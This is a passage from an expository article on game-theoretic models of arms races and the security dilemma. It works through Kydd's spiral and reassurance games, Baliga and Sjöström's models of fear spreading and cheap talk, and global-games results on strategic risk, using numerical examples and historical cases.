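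Above that level all types build, so their beliefs about each other do not change. Below it only greedy states build, so a buildup proves that a state is greedy. Two security seekers cannot frighten each other in either case. Fearon does find a "spiral of hostility" when one state looks much greedier than the other. The state that looks peaceful may or may not then arm, even if it is a security seeker, and the suspect state may or may not arm if it is greedy. If both build, each correctly becomes more suspicious. But this spiral does no harm, because both then have enough weapons that even greedy states would not attack. Fearon's model also has no first-strike advantage, so fear alone gives neither state a reason to attack. For growing suspicion to lead to war, a state must also have something to gain from acting on it first.

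### When a security seeker can afford to hold back

A trusting security seeker reveals its motives by doing what suits it. A fearful one has a harder choice because it thinks its rival may well be greedy. Kydd looks for conditions under which the fearful one can still hold back.

Suppose that every security seeker holds back, including the fearful ones, and only greedy states build. Restraint then proves that a state is peaceful, and a buildup proves that it is greedy. If the rival turns out to be a security seeker, a fearful state that holds back gains the value of avoiding an arms race and perhaps a war. Call this gain B. If the rival is greedy, the state suffers the extra harm, D, of facing an armed aggressor without new weapons of its own. With mistrust μ, restraint is worthwhile if

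(1 − μ)B ≥ μD.

The gain has to be at least as large as the harm when mistrust is 50 percent, and four times as large when mistrust is 80 percent.

This simplified comparison helps explain why, in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, weak states and states that would suffer greatly from arms races and wars are especially likely to hold back from arming to signal peaceful intentions. The more a state would suffer from a race or war, the more it gains by avoiding one. A weak state might lose to a greedy rival even if it armed, so it gives up little by not arming. Holding back is too dangerous when new weapons would decide whether a state survives an attack, or when the state is already nearly sure that its rival is greedy. In those cases, fearful security seekers arm, and their rivals cannot distinguish them from greedy states.

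Restraint also has to be something that a greedy state would not copy. A greedy state could hold back in the first round to lull its rival and attack in the second. It will be less willing to do this if the weapons it forgoes would have helped it win. Kydd concludes that a concession must carry a middling amount of risk. If it has no military importance, an aggressor will make it too, and if it is too dangerous, even a security seeker will refuse. (He later built a separate two-round game around this kind of reassurance.)

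Words alone do not reassure a rational rival. In an interview with the *Daily Telegraph*, the kaiser claimed that Germany was building its navy for use against Japan. The British had no reason to believe this, because a Germany bent on challenging Britain could have said the same just as easily. Kydd notes that the interview worsened relations with Britain.

### Arms races between open opponents

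In the models so far, the states race because they are unsure whether their interests conflict. Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, models the opposite view, which he calls the hawk perspective. His model formalises the deterrence model, which game theorists had studied less than the spiral model or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In it, the two states have a conflict of interest, and they race because it is uncertain whether at least one of them can bear the cost.

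Suppose two states want the same province and both know it. If each knew how long the other could afford to keep arming, the one with less stamina might as well concede at once. Since neither knows, a rich state has a reason to build to show that it can, and a poor state may build for a while, hoping to pass for a rich one. The states update their beliefs by Bayes' rule here too, but they learn about each other's endurance.

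Restraint is risky in this kind of race because a rival trying to find out how much the other side can spend may take restraint for exhaustion and demand more. The rival only has to want the province and be unsure which side will run out of resources first. It doesn't have to be unusually greedy or mistaken, as the aggressor in Jervis's deterrence model does.

### Telling the two kinds of race apart

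Weapons totals rise in both kinds of arms race, so to tell which is under way, it is more useful to look at what each side wants the other to believe. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, separates two situations in which states signal their intentions. In reassurance, a state plays down any conflict between its goals and the other's to avoid provoking opposition. In coercive bargaining, it exaggerates the conflict to win a better deal. A state that is arming in Kydd's 1997 model has a reason to present its weapons as harmless, whereas one in the hawk model has a reason to advertise them and to look as if it could go on building for years.

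A rival can also learn from the issues a government names. According to Yoder, a bargaining state usually wants the other side to know which issues it cares about most, because it hopes for concessions on them. A state with hostile aims trying to appear harmless will blame its unfriendly acts on an issue that matters little to the other side. The kaiser's remark about Japan fits the second pattern well.

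These signs show which kind of race it is, but not whether the builder is greedy. A moderately greedy state and a security seeker both want to look harmless. Yoder adds that the greediest states, by contrast, value what they want so much that they would rather press for it now than win trust first. Loud demands may therefore come from a state bargaining over one province or from one with much larger ambitions.

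Private intelligence estimates would be better evidence, if historians can find them. In a spiral, each government should judge the other's aims to be more hostile after a buildup and less hostile after restraint. In a hawk-type race, its view of the other's aims should stay about the same while its estimate of the other's economy and determination changes.

In some races, neither side's estimate of the other should change. In the main part of Fearon's draft, two equal states with no secrets arm until neither could gain a winning lead by building once more while the other stood still. If an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender to win, each state builds once and stops. If it needs only one and a quarter times as many, each builds five times. An outsider might well call these five rounds of matching buildups a spiral, although neither state had become more afraid.

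Real cases often combine a specific dispute with uncertainty about a rival's wider aims. In Yoder's example, the United States and China bargain over Taiwan while the United States is unsure whether China will use its growing power to uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy. Weapons that China buys to show its determination over Taiwan may also make Americans more worried about its other aims. Historical comparisons can do little to separate the two effects because, as Fearon notes, studies usually find only 20 to 30 arms races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War.

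### Whether the players can act on what they learn

Branislav Slantchev objected that learning makes no strategic difference in most of the models in Kydd's 2005 book, though he made an exception for the two-round reassurance game. In some of the models, the game ends before the players can act on their new beliefs. In others, the new information comes from reports that nobody chose to send, so no player can shape what the other learns. Such models cannot represent bluffing, or probing, in which a state takes a small step to see how its rival responds. Slantchev also wondered how a game without a real passage of time could represent a spiral.

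Much of this criticism does not apply to the 1997 model. Its players start with reports that nobody chose to send, but they then learn from each other's decisions to build and can use what they learn when deciding whether to attack. A state choosing whether to build therefore has to consider what its rival will conclude. A greedy state can also bluff in a simple way, by not building at first and attacking later.

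Slantchev also complained that Kydd's players can only cooperate or not. In the 1997 model, a state can likewise only build or refrain, so it still cannot probe its rival by buying a few ships and waiting for the reaction. It also cannot answer a buildup with a buildup, because all the building happens in the first round. A spiral is supposed to be a sequence of steps, each provoking the next, but Kydd's model contains only one such step, followed by a decision about war.

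Kydd defended the two-round limit by arguing that more rounds would complicate the model without adding much. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the number of rounds is crucial because players cooperate for fear of losing future cooperation. His security seekers cooperate because they prefer to, so a longer future is not essential. This is a good reason to think peace does not depend on more rounds. But it leaves open how far fear would rise over ten rounds of building, and whether a state that armed by mistake in the first round could repair the damage in the second.

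## How a small fear of attack can lead both sides to arm

In the example based on Kydd's model, no security seeker built weapons when only one state in twenty was greedy. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that the same share of greedy states can be enough to make every state arm, however peaceful. Their result differs because their security seekers vary, from almost greedy to very hard to provoke.

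### How fear spreads from type to type

Two countries decide once, at the same moment, whether to build new weapons. A country that builds pays a cost, c. A country gains an advantage, v, if it alone builds, and suffers a harm, d, if only the other builds.

| | The other does not build | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Not building** | 0 | −d |
| **Building** | v − c | −c |

Each country knows only its own cost, which includes more than money. The cost is higher for a leader who would rather spend the budget on fighting poverty and lower for one who enjoys the prestige of new weapons. A country is greedy if its cost is below v, because it would build even if it were sure its rival would not. The others are security seekers.

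Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that v is 0.05, and that d is 1.1. Five percent of countries are then greedy. If a country thinks its rival will build with probability p, building spares it a harm of 1.1 with probability p and brings it 0.05 with probability 1 − p. It should build if its cost is below

1.1p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 1.05p.

Greedy countries always build, so p is at least 0.05, and every country with a cost below about 0.10 should build too. Then p is at least 0.10, so every country with a cost below 0.16 should also build, and so on. The middle column below shows each round of this reasoning, and the right-hand column shows the same for a smaller harm of 0.8.

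| Round of reasoning | Share that builds if d = 1.1 | Share that builds if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 28% | 15% |
| 10 | 63% | 19% |
| 15 | 100% | 20% |

With a harm of 1.1, every country builds by the fifteenth round, and this is the only equilibrium. Even the most peaceful country builds, although it would have held back if it had thought its rival was 90 percent likely to build. Each country correctly expects the other to build, even though both are security seekers in about 90 percent of pairs.

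When greedy countries are rarer, the chain is longer, but every country still builds. If 1 percent are greedy, this takes 27 rounds instead of 15. Peace becomes possible again only if no countries are greedy.

With a harm of 0.8, the spread stops when a fifth of countries build. Countries with costs above 0.8 never build because they would rather be caught unarmed, and this gives others less reason to build. Since at most 80 percent of countries can build, those with costs above 0.65 have no reason to. The same reasoning lowers the limit to 0.54 in the next round, and eventually to 0.2. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström give a formula for the stopping point, which for costs between 0 and 1 is v/(1 − d + v). In this example, fear raises the share of countries that build from 5 percent to 20 percent. Schelling had looked for this kind of partial increase but could not produce it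 with players who calculate.

### How much the result depends on near-greedy types

Fear reaches every country, however rare greed is, only if the share of countries with costs below c, multiplied by d, is at least c for every value of c. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. Under it, each country would build if it expected every country with a lower cost to do so. If costs are evenly spread, the condition holds whenever d is at least as large as the highest cost.

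The condition fails if countries with low costs are rare. For example, if v is still 0.05 and d is still 1.1, but the share of countries with costs below c is c squared, only 0.25 percent of countries are greedy and few others are close to it. There is then an equilibrium in which only about 0.28 percent of countries build. If costs were evenly spread, having 0.25 percent of countries greedy would be enough to make every country build.

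So both sides can arm even when there is almost no greed, but this requires many countries that are nearly greedy, many that are slightly less so, and so on, with no large gap. Kydd's model has only two types, with a very large gap between them. The countries must also be quite unsure of each other's costs. If each is nearly certain that the other's cost is close to 0.5, for example, they can keep the peace.

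The chain can also break if everybody knows one country's cost. In the example with a harm of 1.1, a country whose known cost is above about 0.10 can safely hold back, because its only worry is the 5 percent chance that its rival is greedy. A security-seeking rival knows this and can hold back as well. In the basic game, a reputation for peaceful motives did not protect a country whose own mistrust was too high. It can help here because the country's mistrust is low and the main danger was that its rival would arm out of fear.

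### When each side sees the situation slightly differently

Fear can spread in much the same way between two countries that know they are both security seekers, if each has slightly different information about their shared situation. This problem is called strategic risk. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed global games, the standard method for studying it, in 1993. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applied the method to war.

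In one version of the basic game between two security seekers, the value of mutual peace varies, and each player observes it with a small private error. Even security seekers would attack if peace were worth less than g. A player who observes a value slightly above g may therefore attack first, for fear that the other has observed a value slightly below g and is about to attack. Players who observe slightly higher values then have to fear such a player and may attack for the same reason, and so on.

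To see where this stops, suppose that players attack if they observe a value below some cutoff and hold back if they observe one above it. A player who observes exactly the cutoff thinks that the other is equally likely to have observed more or less, and so gives an even chance to an attack. More accurate observation doesn't change this, because it brings the two observations closer together without showing which is higher. At the cutoff, restraint and aggression must pay the same:

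½ × (value of peace) − ½ × l = ½ × g,

so the cutoff is g + l. In the basic game peace is worth 1. As the errors shrink towards zero, players can therefore keep the peace only if g + l is below 1. Otherwise both attack. (Both attacking remains an equilibrium below that limit too, as it was in the basic game.)

The outcome thus depends on which action is better against an even chance of attack. Game theorists call that action risk-dominant. In the basic game, the highest mistrust at which peace was possible is above one half exactly when g + l is below 1. In the running example, where g + l is 1.5, that limit was one third, so those players fight even if neither has any doubt about the other's motives. Schelling's payoffs, with g and l both at 0.5, are on the boundary because they sum to 1.

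*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) traces the beliefs behind a result like this. In its model, each of two countries makes its own estimate of the offence-defence balance. If the true balance is above zero, defence has the advantage and the countries are in a stag hunt. Otherwise they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that their estimates differ by at most one point and that the stag hunt has the payoffs of the running example, so that a country holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. A country whose estimate is below −1 is certain to attack. To be two-thirds sure that the other's estimate is above −1, a country needs an estimate of at least −0.67. The other country also needs an estimate of at least −0.67 to hold back, so the first must be two-thirds sure that the other's estimate is above that level, which requires its own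 estimate to be at least −0.33. Each further step of this reasoning raises the required estimate by another third of a point, and no estimate is high enough to meet every requirement.

A country with an estimate of 10 is sure that both sides would gain from peace, sure that the other side is sure of it, and sure that the other side knows this too. Its doubts begin only several layers further along this endless chain of beliefs. Probably no government reasons that far, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how their counterparts see them.

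The even chance depends on assuming that each side thinks the other is equally likely to have made a higher or a lower estimate than its own. If each side thinks the other has probably made the more pessimistic estimate, peace can break down even when g + l is below 1.

### Guns, nuclear weapons and unequal armies

Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this approach to ask when weapons keep the peace. In their model, two groups choose in each period whether to attack, and the first attack starts a war. A group can have two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what it would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the preemptive motive is what it would save by attacking an aggressive opponent instead of being caught unprepared. In the basic game, the predatory motive is g − 1 and the preemptive motive is l.

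If both sides knew the value of peace exactly, only the predatory motive would decide whether peace was possible. More weapons on both sides would then always favor peace, because they make war worse for everyone, including the attacker. With strategic risk, the preemptive motive also matters, and more weapons can make peace harder to sustain if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than they hurt the attacker.

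In this invented example, peace is worth 10 to each side. Peace lasts if the payoff from attacking first, plus the payoff from a simultaneous war, minus the payoff from being attacked by surprise, is less than 10.

| Weapons on both sides | Attacking first | Simultaneous war | Being surprised | Total to compare with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few** | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8: peace is possible |
| **Many guns** | 5 | 2 | −4 | 11: both attack |
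| **Nuclear weapons** | −98 | −99 | −100 | −97: peace is possible |

The guns make attacking less profitable, but they make being attacked so much worse that peace breaks down. Nuclear weapons restore peace because a war would ruin both sides no matter who began it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing direct fighting in the Cold War and blame semi-automatic weapons for fuelling civil wars in Africa. Their argument about nuclear weapons assumes that striking first would hardly help, an assumption weakened by missiles with several warheads.

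Unequal strength can also help keep the peace, because the stronger side has less to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side, which would lose anyway, has less to gain by striking first. But inequality always increases the stronger side's temptation to attack, so it could only do harm if both sides knew the value of peace exactly. When the sides differ, peace requires that the product of what each would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent exceed the product of their preemptive motives.

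Suppose again that peace is worth 10 to each side. If equals would get 7 by attacking first, and each has a preemptive motive of 4, they fight because 3 × 3 is less than 4 × 4. Now suppose that the stronger side would get 9 by attacking first and the weaker side 2, and that both preemptive motives fall to 1. Peace is possible because 1 × 8 exceeds 1 × 1. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive, because the stronger side would attack if doing so were worth more than 10.

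Fear of a surprise attack also changes the case for peacekeepers who arrive late. If neither side has this fear, a promise to stop the war after a year reduces the losses an aggressor risks. Under strategic risk, when each side fears the other may attack first, the promise also limits what a victim can lose, which makes both sides less anxious to strike first. According to Chassang and Padro i Miquel, late intervention tends to help in wars where the victim of the first attack keeps falling further behind. Where victims can recover and retaliate, it is worse than no intervention.

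### How talk can stop the spread of fear

If each country arms mainly because it worries that the other is afraid of it, talking might keep both from arming. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody, which includes an arms treaty that no one can enforce. As with the kaiser's interview, the difficulty is that every country wants its rival unarmed, so a greedy country will offer the same assurances as a peaceful one.

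Baliga and Sjöström solve this problem by using the fact that countries also want to know what the other side will do, so that they can do the same. How much a country values this knowledge depends on its cost of arming. Countries with very low costs will arm almost regardless of what the other side does, while those with high costs can tolerate some risk of being caught unarmed. Countries in between gain the most from knowing the other side's choice, and they will accept a higher chance of an arms race in exchange for that certainty.

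In the equilibrium, each country announces either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to build. The very tough countries (those with the lowest costs) and the peaceable ones say "Dove", while the fairly tough ones in between say "Hawk".

| | Very tough | Fairly tough | Peaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough** | Both build | Both build | Only the very tough one builds |
| **Fairly tough** | Both build | Neither builds | Both build |
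| **Peaceable** | Only the very tough one builds | Both build | Neither builds |

Two countries that say "Hawk" can trust each other, because a greedy country would have said "Dove". Two that say "Dove" know that neither is fairly tough, so fear can't spread through fairly tough countries to peaceable ones. If very tough countries are rare enough, the peaceable ones will risk meeting one.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the probability of an arms race falls towards zero as greedy countries become rarer, though it falls rather slowly in the example with a harm of 1.1. Solving their equations with 5 percent of countries greedy gives 27 percent very tough countries, 11 percent fairly tough and 62 percent peaceable. Neither side builds in 39 percent of pairs, only one builds in 33 percent, and both build in 28 percent. If one country in a thousand is greedy, neither side builds in 82 percent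 of pairs. Without talk, both sides would build every time, so talk helps a lot in both cases, but betrayals are common when 5 percent of countries are greedy. Some betrayal is unavoidable, because a greedy country never says anything that would warn its rival.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of these strategies. Churchill's proposal to Germany of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was a sincere dovish message, which Germany rejected, while Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain was an insincere one. They treat Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later signed arms-control agreements with it, as a hawk. His case does not fit the model well, because a hawk in the model keeps the peace only with another hawk.

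Talk by outsiders can make both sides more likely to build. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist from one country who wants that country to be aggressive and knows its leader's true cost. The extremist can make a public provocation, and their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000. With the numbers used earlier and a harm of 0.8, each side would build with a probability of 20 percent without an extremist. After a provocation, the extremist's own country builds for certain and its rival builds with a probability of 80 percent. Even without a provocation, the rival builds with a probability of about 44 percent, because an extremist has no need to provoke a leader who is already going to build. Neither side can ignore the extremist, since each expects the other to react.

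### Why talk may fail

Acharya and Ramsay are much more pessimistic about talk between the countries themselves. In their main examples, if only one country can speak, neither country holds back, however many messages the speaker can choose from. If both can speak and each has two possible messages, the probability of peace is still zero as long as peace is only slightly better than exploiting an opponent that holds back.

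The two models differ in what the countries don't know. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each country is unsure of the other's cost of building arms, and the two costs are independent. What a country gains from building therefore depends on its own cost and on what its rival does, so countries with different costs have different reasons for choosing what to say. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, both countries are unsure of the offence-defence balance. A country whose estimate is just low enough to make it attack is in almost the same position as one whose estimate is just high enough to make it hold back. If the second could send a reassuring message, the first would send it too, hoping to catch its rival off guard, and the message would no longer reassure.

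Neither result rules out the other. Acharya and Ramsay think their kind of uncertainty resembles that of 1914, when governments misjudged what military technology could do, more than that of the 1930s, when the question was what Germany wanted. They acknowledge that they have no general theorem. Their proof for two-sided talk requires l to be more than seven times 1 − g. In the running example l is only twice 1 − g, so they have ruled out successful talk by one side there, but not by both. Baliga and the economist Stephen Morris had already found an example in which talk succeeds even though the two sides' information is closely related, so a close relation is not enough to make talk fail.

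Whether free messages carry information also depends on the number of types. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a version of the basic game in which successive generations meet and every player is either a security seeker or greedy. Under the paper's standard assumptions, free messages carry no information because there is no fairly tough group to set itself apart. Messages carry some information if their cost differs very slightly between types, which is a small step towards costly signals.

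### When aggression deters

All these results assume that a country is more inclined to attack when it thinks its rival will. Economists call such actions strategic complements. In other disputes, a country that expects an attack would rather give way, which makes the actions strategic substitutes. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worse for both than swerving. A sensible driver who thinks the other may be reckless becomes more cautious. A small fear of greed therefore does not spread in chicken as it does in a stag hunt, and it may even keep the peace.

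Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, ask when aggression deters the other side and when it provokes aggression in return. In their model, two countries share a territory and each may move troops in to claim more of it. If only one does so, the other can concede or fight. If both do, they fight. When war would do great harm, a country that expects a challenge prefers to concede, so aggression deters. When war would do little harm and moving first gives a large military advantage, a country that expects a challenge has more reason to move its own troops in, provided that losing a piece of land hurts more than gaining the same amount would help.

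The prospect of a more damaging war can also make conflict more likely in this model. Each side will concede more to avoid such a war, which makes a challenge more tempting, and sometimes both sides challenge at once. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, supported the Cuban revolution in 1960 apparently because he was convinced that the United States would back down from a major war. Once each side would give up the whole territory to avoid war, further increases in the expected damage only discourage challenges. The conclusion that highly damaging wars produce games of chicken depends on a country being able to avoid war by conceding. If countries instead fear a surprise attack that starts a war automatically, such wars can produce spirals too.

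*The Hobbesian Trap* describes a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction and a powerful opponent that is either fearful or greedy. A fearful opponent attacks if it thinks the weapons probably exist, and a greedy one attacks if it thinks they probably don't. Saddam Hussein had such weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he was untruthful about them both times. Baliga and Sjöström show that secrecy can prevent an attack by either type of opponent if some perceived chance that the weapons exist is high enough to deter a greedy opponent but low enough not to alarm a fearful one. Compulsory inspections would then make war more likely, because a fearful opponent would attack if they proved that the weapons exist, and a greedy one would attack if they proved that they don't.

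## The case that rational security seekers can reassure each other

Acharya and Ramsay showed that talk can fail when speaking carries no risk. But a government can also disarm while it still fears its rival, which is riskier than only offering an assurance. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, point out that Acharya and Ramsay's model leaves out such acts, so it does not refute Kydd, whose theory depends on them. Kydd's position, the most optimistic in the debate, holds in its strongest form that two security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, however little they trust each other at the start.

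### What gives a peaceful state away

Kydd made the general case in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other*, published in 1997, the same year as his spiral model. A security seeker can look much like an aggressive state posing as one, so other security seekers have to look for actions that a security seeker would take and an aggressive state would not. Kydd thought that states take such actions often enough for security seekers to recognise one another.

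Yoder and Haynes list several examples from this article and from work by Jervis and Glaser. A state can cut its military spending, pass up an easy chance to expand, or buy mainly defensive weapons. Each of these steps limits what a greedy state could conquer, while a security seeker gives up much less.

Kydd also looked for evidence in domestic politics. A government that respects ethnic minorities and human rights probably has peaceful aims abroad, if its values at home carry over to its foreign policy. A leader can also publicly embrace a pacifist ideology. Voters who take it seriously will punish the leader for starting a war of conquest later, so a leader who plans such a war has a reason to avoid the ideology. Yoder doubts that this works well. A public commitment to peace also limits how the leader can respond to other countries, some of which may be dangerous. Voters are also often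 hawkish. In some experiments, they punished leaders less for breaking a promise of restraint than for backing down from a threat, and in others they did not punish the broken promise at all.

Several weak clues can together reassure a government. Suppose it starts with a trust of 0.2 and sees its rival do three things, each twice as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy state. The odds that the rival is a security seeker rise from 1:4 to 2:1, which raises trust to about 0.67. This calculation assumes that the three acts are independent pieces of evidence, which they might not be if a greedy state knew what its rival was looking for and did all three on purpose.

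### A small test before the main one

Kydd dealt with deliberate deception in the reassurance game, which he introduced in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed in his 2005 book. Two states choose between restraint and aggression twice, at the same moment each time, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. The two rounds have the same form but can differ in importance. Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs for the second round, which is the main one:

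| | Security seeker gets | Greedy type gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are restrained** | 2 | 1 |
| **It attacks a restrained rival** | 1 | 2 |
| **It is restrained and the rival attacks** | −1 | −1 |
| **Both attack** | 0 | 0 |

For a security seeker, these are Schelling's payoffs doubled, so in a single round restraint is rational only if trust is at least one half. The first-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by s, the size of the first-round stakes, so if s is 0.5, the first round counts half as much as the second. Both sides have the same trust, t. Suppose t is below one half, so that two security seekers would fight if they had only the second round.

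Now suppose security seekers hold back in the first round and greedy types attack. In the main round, a security seeker holds back only if both sides did so in the first. If neither type would do better by acting like the other, this is a separating equilibrium, meaning the types act differently and so reveal themselves.

A security seeker that holds back gets 2s + 2 if its rival is also a security seeker, and loses s if its rival is greedy. If it attacks instead, it gets s from a security seeker, but it now looks greedy and gets nothing in the main round. Restraint is at least as good if

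t(2s + 2) − (1 − t)s ≥ ts,

which rearranges to s ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

A greedy type that attacks at once gets 2s from a security seeker and nothing afterwards. If it pretends to be peaceful, it gets only s from a security seeker in the first round but can exploit it for 2 in the main round. If the rival is greedy too, pretending costs it s. Attacking at once is at least as good if

2ts ≥ t(s + 2) − (1 − t)s,

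which rearranges to s ≥ 2t.

The first-round stakes must therefore lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). When trust (t) is 0.2, the range is 0.40 to 0.67. The table gives each type's expected payoffs within this range, above it and below it, with the better choice in bold.

| First-round stakes | Security seeker holds back | Security seeker attacks | Greedy type pretends | Greedy type attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
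| 0.2 | **0.32** | 0.04 | **0.28** | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.20** |
| 1 | 0.00 | **0.20** | −0.20 | **0.40** |

When the stakes in the first round are 0.2, greedy states hold back to look peaceful, so restraint doesn't reveal a state's motives. When the stakes are 1, the first round is as dangerous as the main one, and even security seekers attack. At 0.5, restraint proves that a state is a security seeker. Two security seekers then keep the peace in the main round, although each initially thought the other was 80 percent likely to be greedy.

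### Why some gesture always works, and when it does not

A state that holds back in the first round has a chance of t of getting 2 in the main round. A security seeker gets it from peace and a greedy type gets it from betrayal, so either would accept an expected loss of up to 2t in the first round for that chance. A greedy type loses s by holding back, whatever its rival does. A security seeker also loses s if the rival is greedy, but if the rival holds back too, it does better by s than if it had attacked. Its expected loss from holding back is therefore (1 − 2t)s. Since this is always less than s, some stakes are always low enough for a security seeker to hold back but too high for a greedy type to do so.

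Kydd concluded that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". With these payoffs he is right, but the range narrows as trust falls:

| Trust | Smallest stakes that work | Largest stakes that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

A security seeker that is almost sure its rival will attack expects to pay nearly the full price, just as a greedy type would.

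This is a serious problem for offensive realists such as Mearsheimer, who hold that great powers have to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes call offensive realism incoherent as an account of rational states, because a rational state cannot ignore an act that a greedy rival would not have chosen. But this game, like the basic one, has an equilibrium in which everyone attacks, whatever the level of trust. Yoder and Haynes set it aside, as Kydd does, because states that trust each other enough would be unlikely to choose to fight when both would be better off at peace. They add that restraint in the first round also shows each side what the other intends to do next. This explains well why peace lasts once it has begun, but it is less clear why two deeply suspicious states would expect restraint from each other in the first place.

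The result also depends on how much a greedy state could gain by waiting. According to *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The payoffs above meet this condition because the main round offers both types the same prize of 2. If a greedy state is growing stronger and could instead get 3 by exploiting its rival in the main round, the smallest stakes that deter pretence rise from 2t to 3t, while the largest that a security seeker will accept stay the same. With a trust of 0.2, the range shrinks to 0.60–0.67. If trust is below one sixth, no stakes work, because the greedy state is then more willing than the security seeker to take the risk.

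Yoder describes this problem in American relations with China. In the early 2000s, China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order. But a hostile China would also have cooperated then, to avoid American opposition while its economy grew. American observers could therefore learn little from China's cooperation about what it would do once it was stronger.

In defense of reassurance, Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which it remains possible while power is shifting. In *Offsetting Uncertainty*, Haynes and Yoder study issues on which an act counts as cooperative only if it suits the other side. They find that states behave more honestly on such issues when each is unsure what the other wants, because a greedy state finds it harder to please a rival whose wishes it does not know.

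The game also keeps each state's type the same in both rounds, an assumption that critics who stress changing intentions reject.

### Whether a real gesture can be the right size

Critics of reassurance object that a gesture must be neither too small nor too large, which they call a "Goldilocks problem". Yoder and Haynes associate this objection with Evan Montgomery and Rosato. Rosato set out his wider doubts in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (winter 2014–15), and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

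The objection has some force. When trust is 0.05, the stakes of the first round must be between 10 and 11 percent of those of the main round. No government can value the withdrawal of a tank division that precisely, and its rival would have to value it the same way.

Reassurance is even harder when the two states' levels of trust differ. A state with a trust of 0.2 needs stakes of 0.40 to 0.67, while a state with a trust of 0.1 needs 0.20 to 0.25, so no single size of gesture suits both. Yoder and Haynes report that Kydd's conclusions still hold when trust is unequal. With the payoffs used here, though, the two sides would need gestures of different sizes to reveal their motives at the same time.

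But a gesture can help even when it is too small. With a trust of 0.2 and stakes of 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which one greedy type in eight pretends to be peaceful. A state that sees its rival hold back in the first round raises its trust from 20 to 67 percent, and a security seeker then holds back in the main round three times in four. Two security seekers therefore keep the peace about 56 percent of the time, although they would always have fought without the first round. A gesture that is slightly too large achieves nothing, because security seekers refuse to make it, so in this example a state unsure of the right size should err on the small side.

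The hardest cases should also be rare if states' trust is calibrated. When both sides have a trust of 0.05, only one pair in 400 consists of two security seekers, so there are few tragic conflicts to prevent. When both have a trust of 0.3, nine pairs in 100 do, and the first round's stakes can be anywhere from 60 to 150 percent of the main round's. The sizing objection matters most when two security seekers trust each other much less than the facts warrant, as old enemies might.

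Low trust also leaves a security seeker with little reason to try. In a separating equilibrium, the most it can gain by holding back instead of attacking is 4t². With a trust of 0.2, this is 0.16, or 8 percent of what peace in the main round is worth. With a trust of 0.05 it is 0.01, or half of one percent. Even if a state found exactly the right gesture, a small extra expense or a slight doubt about how its rival would read the gesture could be enough to put it off. (In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found that low trust did make reassurance less common.)

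### What reassurance costs a peaceful state

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a security seeker often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove its motives. Montgomery thinks reassurance is no easier even in Jervis's safest world, where defence is easier than attack and needs different weapons. When defence has the advantage, even greedy states have reason to buy defensive weapons, so a security seeker must make large concessions to distinguish itself from them. It can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

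The reassurance game supports his claim about large concessions. Suppose that defence is so effective that a restrained state loses only 0.1, instead of 1, when its rival attacks. Greedy types then lose so little by pretending to be restrained that, with a trust of 0.2, they would do it unless the first-round stakes were at least 1.43, which would make the test more important than the main round.

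However, security seekers need proof less in such a world. They have so little to lose that they can hold back in the main round whenever their trust is above 9 percent, even if the first round has taught them nothing. They need proof most when attack is easy. If a restrained state loses 4 when its rival attacks, restraint in a single round requires 80 percent trust. At 20 percent trust, a first-round gesture can still work, but only with stakes between 0.118 and 0.133. This narrow range in the most dangerous world is therefore more worrying than the difficulty Montgomery finds in the safest one.

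A gesture may also expose a state to third countries. Yoder notes that a state that disarms to calm one rival has fewer weapons to use against its other rivals. If this exposure lowers either type's payoff from first-round restraint by a further s, whatever its rival does, then with the original payoffs and a trust of 0.2, the range of workable stakes falls from 0.40–0.67 to 0.20–0.25.

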